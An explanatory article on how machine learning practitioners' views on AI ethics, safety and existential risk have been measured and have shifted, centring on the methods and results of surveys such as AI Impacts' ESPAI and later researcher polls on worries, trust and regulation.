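# How machine learning practitioners' attitudes toward ethics and risk have shifted

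## Who the practitioners are and how their attitudes are measured

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by people. Since the early 2010s, researchers have studied what the people who build these programs think about the ethics and dangers of their work. They have sent questionnaires to tens of thousands of practitioners, conducted interviews, observed practitioners at work, read their papers and counted their signatures on open letters. Opinions have shifted over that time, but the apparent size of the shift depends a good deal on whom researchers asked and how they worded the questions.

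### The people

A practitioner is anyone who researches, builds or deploys machine learning systems, in a university, a company or a public body. Nobody keeps a register of practitioners, so O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) built their own list of AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey from University College London. They collected 165,226 names from four years of articles on arXiv, a site where scientists post papers before journals accept them. The list leaves out engineers who build products and never publish.

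Academic authors are the easiest to reach because their papers list their email addresses. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations. Company researchers also publish, and appear in the same samples in smaller numbers. Product engineers, who put models into products such as search engines and hiring tools, appear more often in interview studies. One of these, *It is currently hodgepodge* (2023), covers 23 practitioners from 10 organisations and groups them by whether they work on the product (designers, product managers), the model (engineers, data scientists) or its governance (policy advisers, auditors).

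Responsible AI staff are company employees whose job is to keep products fair, safe and lawful. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2022) identified seven occupations, including engineer, manager and policy analyst, from 79 job advertisements and interviews with 14 people in these jobs. Safety researchers study how to keep AI reliable and controllable. Some work at universities and others at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, categorizes safety researchers separately from academics and industry professionals. But a safety researcher at Anthropic is also a company researcher, so comparisons between groups may depend on how the investigator classifies people who fit more than one.

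### Ethics, safety and existential risk

AI ethics is work on harms and wrongs such as bias, loss of privacy, surveillance and unfair labour. AI safety is work on keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, often with catastrophic outcomes in mind. The worst of those outcomes fall under existential risk. *Existential Risk* repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of such a risk as one that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. For humans, that means extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power over the future, which could happen without anyone being killed.

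In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) describe safety researchers as seeing a problem of control where ethics researchers see a problem of justice. Suppose a program that sorts job applications turns down too many women. Someone trained in AI ethics will probably ask whose past decisions the program learned from and who is accountable to the women it rejected. A safety researcher is more likely to ask whether the designers gave it the wrong target and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. Critics of the safety side argue that talk of improbable catastrophes draws money and attention away from people whom AI is already hurting, while critics of the ethics side answer that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into anything an engineer can build.

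Roytburg and Miller measured how separately the two groups work, using 6,442 ethics and safety papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both fields, and 83.1% of the co-authorship ties were between people in the same category. However, 51% of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the separation is less complete than it appears from the first two percentages.

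Safety researchers disagree about what "safety" covers. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should cover any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy. They grant that many people in the field talk and act as if it meant preventing catastrophes from future systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, an ordinary engineering problem. Their search terms included "robust", so they were almost certain to find such work. Still, a researcher can evidently work on safety for years without holding any view about extinction.

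Official documents and AI lab employees also mix the two fields. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review for governments, groups loss of control with unreliable systems and lists both alongside criminal misuse and effects on the labour market, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter by current and former frontier lab employees, lists risks including inequality, misinformation and human extinction in a single sentence. So a practitioner who tells a pollster that AI safety deserves more money may have any of these risks in mind.

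### The period in outline

Hardly anyone surveyed practitioners' attitudes before 2015. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a survey run in 2012 and 2013, lists little earlier work beyond a 1973 report of a poll of 67 computer scientists, some questions put to a conference audience in 2006, and two conference polls with 21 and 35 respondents. Concern with fairness and with military uses of AI grew from about 2016, while companies and governments drew up ethical principles, but *AI Ethics in Industry* (2019) could still cite only a few empirical studies of what developers did about them. Existential risk stayed at the margin of technical work for longer. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) begins by reporting no known technical research agenda that explicitly discusses the subject at length. The argument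 over extinction became public in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published an open letter acknowledging the risk. Current and former employees of frontier labs warned of the dangers in an open letter in 2024. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help develop the means of slowing AI.

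### The kinds of evidence

Most of what is known about practitioners in industry comes from interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) covers 161 empirical studies, including two from 2019 and 49 from 2024. Of these, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 interviewees per study, 28 used surveys, and 26 used workshops. Some combined methods. About 80% included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

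Surveys can reach thousands of people and produce shares and averages, which interviews cannot, but they are poor at explaining why people hold their views. In one survey, practitioners prioritized fairness, inclusiveness and dignity, while the general public put more weight on safety, privacy and performance. Because the rankings could not show how people had arrived at them, a later study, *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), used interviews.

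Interviewers can follow a person's reasoning and hear about bosses, deadlines and doubts that questionnaire writers did not think to include. However, their samples are small and seldom random. *It is currently hodgepodge* covers people whom a recruitment agency had picked because they already applied responsible AI values in their jobs, so it can show how such people work but not how common they are. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which asked safety and ethics researchers about the place of human subjects in their field, has a similar weakness. It acknowledges that its interviewees were volunteers who probably already liked such research, and that too few came from industry.

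Both methods depend on what people say. *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), a paper on sociological method, calls the mistake of inferring behavior from such accounts the "attitudinal fallacy". It recommends ethnography, in which a researcher spends long periods with people and watches what they do. An observer on a product team can see whether anyone formally raises a fairness problem that the team has discussed informally. But ethnography takes months and requires a company's permission. Only three of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed used contextual inquiry, a shorter method of watching and questioning people as they work.

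Studies of documents don't depend on people agreeing to answer questions. Thousands of research papers, job advertisements and impact statements (passages in a paper on the work's possible effects on society) exist, and they record what people wrote at the time rather than what they remember later. But people write them for reviewers, employers or the law, so they may not reflect the writers' own attitudes. Rismani and Moon added interviews to their analysis of job advertisements because a recruiter's description of a job may not match the actual work.

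Open letters, protests and resignations carry more weight than survey answers because they require people to give something up, if only their anonymity. But they don't show what share of practitioners hold a view. The colleagues who did not add their names to the 1,200 signatures of July 2026 may have disagreed, feared their employer or never seen the text. Some letters are hardly a measure of practitioners' attitudes. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports more than 50,000 names under a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), including religious leaders and political figures.

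Researchers rarely record directly what practitioners do when they face a choice, though such studies would settle many arguments. Deng and colleagues counted two controlled experiments among 161 studies.

### How to read a survey

A *sampling frame* is the list from which researchers choose whom to invite. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), for example, used a list of people who had published at leading machine learning conferences in 2022.

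The choice of whom to survey can matter more than anything else in a survey's design. Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely it was that machines able to do most human jobs would turn out extremely bad for humanity, an existential catastrophe. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) put the chance at 24% on average, compared with 8% among respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI authors and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The overall average of 18% means very little, because 115 of the 170 responses came from two groups who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom helped to organise.

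The *response rate* is the share of invited people who answer. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 authors for its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and 15% took part, according to the group's *FAQ*. The rate depends on which responses are counted. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 who started the questionnaire, but they analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of those invited.

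Either figure looks alarming to a newcomer. Whether it should depends on *non-response bias*, the error that arises when people who answer differ in their views from people who do not. Women, for example, took part in ESPAI in 2023 at about 66% of the general rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, so their view counts for slightly too little in the totals. The size of the error follows from simple arithmetic. If *r* is the response rate, *A* the share of respondents who hold some opinion and *N* the share of non-respondents who hold it, then

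bias = (1 − *r*) × (*A* − *N*)

If 15% of researchers reply to a survey, and 40% of them fear a catastrophe but only 30% of nonrespondents do, the survey overstates the share who fear one by 0.85 × 10, or 8.5 percentage points. If the two groups have the same views, the error is zero however few reply. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) makes the same point and cites a compilation of 59 studies in which response rates had very little correlation with measured bias. The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Response Rates* (2022) also warns against treating the response rate as a test of accuracy.

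The problem still matters, because nobody observes *N* directly. The National Research Council gives the example of Americans who do volunteer work, who also answer surveys more readily. Surveys with low response rates therefore overstate volunteering, and the usual statistical adjustments do not remove the error. People who already worry about AI might likewise be more willing to answer questions about it. Researchers usually guard against this by keeping the invitation vague. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* described its survey to the experts only as having to do with AI, and 6.2% of those who received the email took part.

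A *framing effect* occurs when the wording or order of a question changes people's answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the report on ESPAI's 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked about high-level machine intelligence. They used the term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents asked to name the year when its chance would reach 50% put that point 17 years away, while the answers of those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

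A *repeated cross-section* is a survey that researchers run several times with a new sample each time, as AI Impacts did with ESPAI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Such a series tracks a population rather than individuals, so researchers cannot tell from the averages alone whether a shift came from practitioners changing their minds or from newcomers with different views entering the field.

### Belief, priority, policy and action

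Accounts of what practitioners think about AI risk often fail to distinguish between believing a risk is likely, ranking it as their top worry, wanting a policy, and acting.

The median ESPAI respondent in 2023 gave about a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% of researchers named existential risk. The samples differ, but the figures would not conflict even if the same people had supplied both, because the first measures a belief and the second a priority. Someone can think that extinction has a one in twenty chance and still worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. Respondents could also name only one worry, so a fear that came second for half of them could score close to zero.

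Practitioners' policy preferences are only loosely related to their beliefs. The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" made one request of the US government, but its signatories expressed differing views in comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought having a plan was better than panicking. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would have preferred the labs to design pacing mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in. Other demands don't depend on any belief about extinction. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported that in early 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees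 urged their companies not to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight.

People don't always do what they say they would do, a discrepancy known as the intention–behaviour gap. Signing a letter is an action, but a person can sign and then go back to the same project. Refusing the project or resigning is a much greater sacrifice. Staying is also hard to interpret, because a frightened engineer may remain at a frontier lab for the salary, or in the belief that a careless successor would do more harm.

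## Repeated surveys that ask for forecasts

Some surveys ask practitioners to forecast when AI will match human workers and how likely AI is to lead to disaster. Müller and Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts has asked conference authors nearly identical questions since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Between 2016 and 2023, the typical estimate of the chance of catastrophe did not change, while support for safety research rose by about twenty percentage points. Over the same period, the expected date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier, with almost all of that change between 2022 and 2023.

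### The first survey and its successor

Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median date for an even chance of this was between 2040 and 2050. In 2016, ESPAI's respondents put an even chance of high-level machine intelligence at 2061. ESPAI set a higher bar, asking about every task rather than most human jobs, so the later date doesn't show that researchers had become more sceptical.

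The earlier survey's average risk estimate of 18% and ESPAI's median of 5% are also closer than they look, because a few very high answers can raise an average without moving the median. The highly cited authors in the earlier survey, the group most like ESPAI's respondents, gave an average of 8%, and ESPAI's 2023 average on a similar question was 9%. Only 29 of those authors replied, so the match may be chance, but the comparison gives no reason to think that leading researchers became more worried over that decade.

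### How AI Impacts runs ESPAI

AI Impacts surveyed authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2016 and 2022. The 2022 invitations went to a random half of the previous year's authors because another research team was using the other half. In total, 738 people took part that year. For 2023 the group added three conferences and a journal. Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and they received 2,778 responses.

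Grace and colleagues also tested whether payment would raise the response rate. They offered one pilot group of about a thousand researchers $50 or an equivalent charitable donation, and offered nothing to another group of the same size. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of 16 minutes, which makes $50 generous. People who did not reply received at least four reminders.

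The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts had used the same tactic in 2016. Grace (2017) explained in *AI hopes and fears in numbers* that researchers would discover only after starting the survey that it asked about human extinction. In that first round, 355 researchers answered the question about long-run outcomes, and nearly four times as many did not.

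The software randomly assigns each person only some of the topics and one wording of each question, which keeps the survey short and lets AI Impacts compare the wordings. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in answers between versions must come from the wording.

The date for high-level machine intelligence takes more work to calculate than the other results. Each respondent supplies three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. The analysts fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. If *F*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that person *i*'s curve gives to arrival by year *t*, the group forecast is the average of the curves,

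*F*(*t*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *F*ᵢ(*t*)

and the published date is the year in which *F*(*t*) reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers give arrival by 2047 chances of 90%, 50% and 10%. Their average is 50%, so the group's date is 2047, though only one of them thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement, so another analyst could get different dates from the same answers.

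AI Impacts ran a fourth round in 2024. In October 2025 it still described the results as "coming soon", and the latest published answers are from October 2023.

### What changed between 2016 and 2023

The table shows the main results for the three published rounds. The results come from Grace and colleagues, except the 2016 response rate, which is calculated from Grace's count of people who did not answer. "Full automation of labour" means the point when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

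| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Response rate | about 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Median chance of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Share wanting safety research prioritized more | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
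| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Year with a 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Support for safety research rose 19 points between 2016 and 2022, then levelled off, with a further rise of only 2 points in 2023. Only 167 people answered the question in 2016, so that year's figure of 49% has a margin of error of about 8 points in either direction. The margin is about 6 points for 2022 and under 3 for 2023. Sampling error can't explain the 19-point rise, but it could easily explain the 2-point one. A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues had already found 68% support, so most of the change had probably happened by then, several years before ChatGPT.

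The question asks how much society should prioritize safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Spending on safety research grew during these years, so a researcher with a fixed idea of the right amount should have become less likely to ask for more. The figures may therefore understate how far opinion moved. It is also hard to tell from them which risks researchers had in mind. AI Impacts defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing the risks of AI, with examples ranging from making algorithms easier to interpret to studying long-term existential risks. In 2023 half the respondents saw an additional example about identifying and reducing bias, and their answers did not differ from those of the other half.

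Related questions better show how highly researchers ranked the problem of control. AI Impacts summarized an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that with a highly advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. They rated it more important than respondents had in 2016, but did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems.

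Support for safety research grew before forecasts of AI's arrival changed much. The date by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, then 13 years earlier in the next 14 months, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. A belief that powerful AI was suddenly close therefore cannot have caused the growth in support.

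Researchers did not expect everything sooner. Between 2022 and 2023, respondents brought forward their forecasts for 21 of 32 specific tasks, but the average shift across all 32 was only one year earlier. Grace and colleagues also compared forecasts for 18 of these tasks with those from 2016, and respondents in the later rounds expected 15 of them to take longer than the 2016 group had. The year by which respondents saw a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was also later in the 2023 survey than in the 2016 survey. Forecasts moved sharply earlier mainly in the middle of the distribution, for the most general milestones.

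AI Impacts tripled the number of venues it surveyed between 2022 and 2023, but this apparently didn't create a false trend by bringing in different people. In 2023, researchers from the two original conferences and those from the added venues gave dates within a few months of each other for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. Newcomers could still account for some of the longer-term change, since respondents in 2023 had worked in their main area of AI for a median of five years, and many had not yet entered it in 2016.

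### Why the date moved and the risk did not

Researchers' forecasts for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but researchers did not become more worried about it. Part of the explanation is that the main risk question leaves out timing. Respondents assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Moving the expected date from 2060 to 2047 doesn't require them to change those percentages.

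Still, many people who worry about AI argue that it will be more dangerous if advanced systems arrive sooner, because there will be less time to learn how to control them. If respondents had generally accepted that argument, their risk estimates should have risen. Either they did not make the connection or something else reassured them at the same time.

The distribution of answers also shifted, although the median stayed at 5%. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average fell from 14% to 9%. A researcher who goes from 20% to 10% lowers the average but doesn't change the median, since both answers are above 5%. People also like round numbers, and 5% is an obvious one for someone who thinks an outcome is unlikely but can't rule it out.

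The fall in the average may not be real, however. In 2022, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the outcomes question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the people who stopped early in 2022 were less worried than those who continued, the 2022 figures were too high, and some of the decline came from fewer people dropping out in 2023. AI Impacts argues in replies to critics that few respondents drop out. This is true of 2023, but in 2016, as in 2022, about a quarter of participants left before reaching this question.

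Answers to separate questions about extinction show no decline. The mean estimate of the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 15.7% in 2022 and 16.2% in 2023, with a median of 5% both times. Only 149 people answered that version in 2022, so a change of less than about four points would have been hard to detect. But taken together, the results don't support a claim that conference authors became much more or much less afraid of catastrophe in the year when the subject began to get wide news coverage.

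### Hope and fear in the same answers

In 2023, 68% of ESPAI respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, something like extinction. A researcher who assigned 60% to the two good outcomes, 25% to a neutral one, 10% to a moderately bad one and 5% to an extremely bad one would be counted in that 48%. Among respondents who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

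Across four questions about extreme harm, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The share was 38% for the question with five outcomes, 41% for the one about the next hundred years, 47% for the one with no time limit, and 51% for the one about human inability to control advanced AI. Grace and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the paper that one respondent in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 25% or higher.

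In 2023, 55% of respondents from the same population said that concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research, down slightly from 59% in 2022. A respondent can consistently believe this and still see some chance of disaster, for instance by thinking that the public worries about malicious robots when it should worry about badly specified goals. But the finding suggests that many researchers who put a 5% or 10% chance on disaster did not see themselves as siding with people who were alarmed about AI.

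In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern eleven possible harms deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with some 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The share was 79% for manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian control, 73% for dangerous groups making weapons such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality. These ratings could reflect how likely or how bad respondents thought a harm would be.

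Respondents disagreed on whether the field should slow down. When asked which rate of global progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose somewhat or much slower, 27% the current speed, and 39% somewhat or much faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The later question was about the most capable systems rather than progress in general, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they raise the possibility that opinion has shifted since ESPAI's last published round.

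### How much the wording matters

ESPAI's most thorough test of wording compares two ways of asking when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. In 2023, *fixed-probabilities* questions, which set chances of 10%, 50% and 90% and asked for the years, produced a wait of 17 years. *Fixed-years* questions, which set periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and asked for the chances, produced a wait of 34 years. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, although a perfectly consistent person would give the same forecast either way.

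The 17-year gap between the two versions' estimates is larger than the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. The researchers' forecast of 2047 therefore depends partly on AI Impacts' decision to give the two versions equal weight. The shift is more reliable, because AI Impacts combined the same two versions in both years. Even the later of the two 2023 estimates, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years.

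AI Impacts finds a still larger gap between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for occupations. Respondents in 2023 gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks, so the two dates are hard to reconcile. AI Impacts asks about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers before asking about all occupations, and thinking about particular jobs may make people notice obstacles. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the difference, which exceeded sixty years in all three rounds.

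The extinction questions depend less on wording, but the median was still 10% among people asked about humans losing control of AI and dying out, and 5% among people asked about extinction from AI in general. The first outcome is one form of the second, so it cannot be more likely. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But naming a specific route to disaster evidently made the disaster seem more likely, and the exact figure of 5% is not very reliable.

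### The dispute over the method

Critics most often complain that too few people respond. AI Impacts responds by citing an analysis of 199 surveys, which found a median response rate of 26% but an expected rate of only around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A rate of 15% is therefore not unusual, but a survey with a typical response rate can still be wrong. Grace and colleagues provide more useful evidence by comparing random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents from 2023. Company researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also under-represented. Neither gap seems to matter much for the risk figures, since academics and company researchers gave the same median and seniority made little difference. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, and respondents who had studied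 there gave a higher median chance of extinction, so this imbalance would if anything make the survey understate concern.

None of these comparisons reveals *N*, the share of non-respondents who hold a view, but it is possible to calculate how far it would have to differ from *A*, the share of respondents, to overturn a result. At a 15% response rate,

share of everyone invited = 0.15 × *A* + 0.85 × *N*

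In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. With a 15% response rate, the median for everyone invited would be 5% or more only if *N*, the share of non-respondents who held that view, was at least (0.50 − 0.15 × 0.58) / 0.85, or about 49%. The median would fall below 5% if the share was more than about nine points lower among non-respondents than among respondents. In the same survey, 38% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 10% chance. If non-respondents were only half as likely to do so, the share among everyone invited would fall to about 22%, which would still mean that more than one researcher in five saw a serious danger.

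The majority for more safety research is less vulnerable to non-response bias. It would disappear only if fewer than about 46% of non-respondents agreed, more than 23 points below the 70% of respondents who did. Changes over time are also more reliable than any single figure, as long as the same sort of people decline each time. If respondents were always ten points more supportive than non-respondents, the surveys would overstate support by about 8 points in 2016 and 8.5 in 2023, so the 21-point rise would barely change. But the kind of person who responds may have changed, because ESPAI was little known in 2016 and has had a lot of publicity since.

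AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "very little" or "a little", meaning the subject had come up in conversation a few times at most, gave a median chance of 5% for human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. Those who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. The first group had so little interest in the subject that they are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn about AI.

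This is good evidence that the 5% median was not produced by people already very worried about AI. It is weaker evidence about people who refuse because they dislike such surveys. In 2024, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain why they had not taken part. Of the twelve who did, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Also, if people who have barely considered the question produce the same median as everyone else, many of the answers behind that median are quick guesses. Two tables in the paper's appendix are also inconsistent about the more thoughtful group's answers on extremely bad outcomes. One gives a median of 5%, while the other shows 71% of the group answering more than 10%, which is impossible if the median is 5%.

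Critics also suspect that the questions lead people toward catastrophic answers. AI Impacts replies that it tested the questions on researchers who reasoned aloud, and that half of the respondents were asked about everyday harms such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Four different wordings also produced medians of 5% or 10%. However, all four mention extinction and ask for a percentage, so their agreement doesn't show how people would answer in a different format. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, which AI Impacts cites, college graduates first read examples of improbable events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of existential risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. AI Impacts answers that it knows of no replication, and that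 a person who means one in a million would be more likely to enter 0% or 1% than 5%. The second point is persuasive for a population trained in mathematics, but AI Impacts could settle the question by trying the "1 in X" format on some of its own respondents.

The organiser's interest in existential risk is another possible source of bias. Researchers who recognize the name AI Impacts might be unusually sympathetic, and Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2023 round, also fund work on AI risk. In 2022 Katja Grace, who leads the survey, tried invitations with different logos and affiliations and found no systematic effect on response rates, though this was not a controlled experiment. AI Impacts says that money for such surveys is easy to find, which gives it less incentive to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce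 bias.

A rough calculation also puts a limit on how much the AI safety community could have distorted the result. About 10% of respondents said they had taken a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, about 53% of the other respondents did too, so the median without the interested group would still be 5%. The organiser's interests probably affected the choice of questions more than the answers.

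The most fundamental objection to these surveys is that nobody has a sound basis for the numbers. AI researchers are not trained forecasters, and no tested model converts knowledge of neural networks into a probability of extinction. Grace and colleagues concede most of this. They note that respondents disagree so widely that most of them must be far from the truth. They also cite Karger and colleagues, who found that people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, against 3% among AI experts. They defend the surveys by arguing that governments have to act on some guess about the future, and that the public had often heard that nobody who works in AI is worried. Sincere answers can refute that claim even if the forecasts are wrong.

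ESPAI can be good evidence of attitudes even if its respondents' forecasts turn out to be wrong. But asking for a percentage is a strange way to find out what is on someone's mind, particularly if they had hardly thought about the question before being emailed an offer of $50 to answer it. O'Donovan and colleagues instead asked an open question about worries. According to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team valued researchers' answers for what they revealed about current perceptions of risk, not as predictions.

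## Surveys that ask about worries, trust and policy

Several surveys have asked practitioners what worries them, whom they trust and which rules they would accept. Most respondents expect AI to do at least as much good as harm, and they worry more about how people will use it than about human extinction. They also tend to distrust armies and to think companies have too much control over research.

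Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues ran the earliest of these surveys in 2019 and reported it in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), polled specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with human language, a few months before ChatGPT's release. O'Donovan and colleagues ran their survey in the summer of 2024 and also summarise three others, by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society; the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation; and Luye Bao and two colleagues.

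| Survey | Date | Responses analysed | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 | Authors at the conferences NeurIPS and ICML |
| Michael and colleagues | May–June 2022 | 327 | Authors of at least two recent NLP papers |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | Authors of AI papers on arXiv |
| AAAI | Published 2025 | 475 | Members of the society |
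| Pew | Published 2025 | 1,013 | People Pew classed as AI experts |
| Bao and colleagues | Published 2025 | 2,352 | Corresponding authors of journal articles on AI |

Academics made up between 73% and 80% of respondents in the first three surveys. The share was lower, at 68%, in a random sample of people who had not replied to the 2019 survey. These surveys therefore provide little evidence about product engineers.

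### Trust and regulation

Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how much they would trust various organisations to act in the public's best interests if those organisations could strongly shape advanced AI. Each respondent rated five randomly chosen organisations on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust). Scientific associations and an imagined international research body similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory, both scored above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. Among the companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored highest. Facebook scored lowest of the American companies, and the three Chinese companies scored below every American company except Facebook.

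Researchers trusted the military much less than the American public did. Those working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, while a representative sample of American adults, answering a similar question in 2018, gave it 1.56. Researchers trusted the United Nations more than the public did, giving it 1.74 compared with the public's 1.06. Only 56 US-based researchers rated the US military, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

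The organisations that researchers trusted most had little influence over AI in 2019, while the companies had a great deal. Later surveys suggest that this imbalance bothers practitioners. In 2022, 74% of the NLP researchers agreed that private firms had too much influence over their field. Academics were the most likely to agree, but 58% of respondents in industry also agreed. In 2024, most respondents to a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues agreed that the technology industry played too big a role in setting research priorities.

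The scores for particular companies are probably out of date. OpenAI, for instance, had announced its change from a non-profit to a partly commercial company only six months before the 2019 survey began.

O'Donovan and colleagues report that the experts Pew surveyed were more optimistic about AI than the American public, but that both groups wanted more regulation. In their own survey, two-thirds of researchers said that whoever builds an AI system should be responsible for its effects on the world. O'Donovan's team found this surprising because developers of other technologies have often left responsibility to users.

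Only one researcher in four thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Among academics, 47% wanted companies to get explicit permission from the original creator, as did 43% of industry researchers. Fewer of the British public (37%) wanted this, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among people who gave an opinion, the share wanting permission was close to half in both groups.

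### Publishing research and working for the military

In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, saying that people might use it maliciously, and practitioners argued about whether a laboratory should ever hold research back. Zhang and colleagues asked whether research institutions should practise "pre-publication review" of work that might do harm. They defined this as a discussion of at least an hour, involving the lead and senior authors, that could end in a decision not to publish part of the work. About 59% of respondents agreed, 20% strongly and 39% somewhat. The question described the demands on researchers' time, and respondents were told to take that burden into account, so they were agreeing to more than a vague principle.

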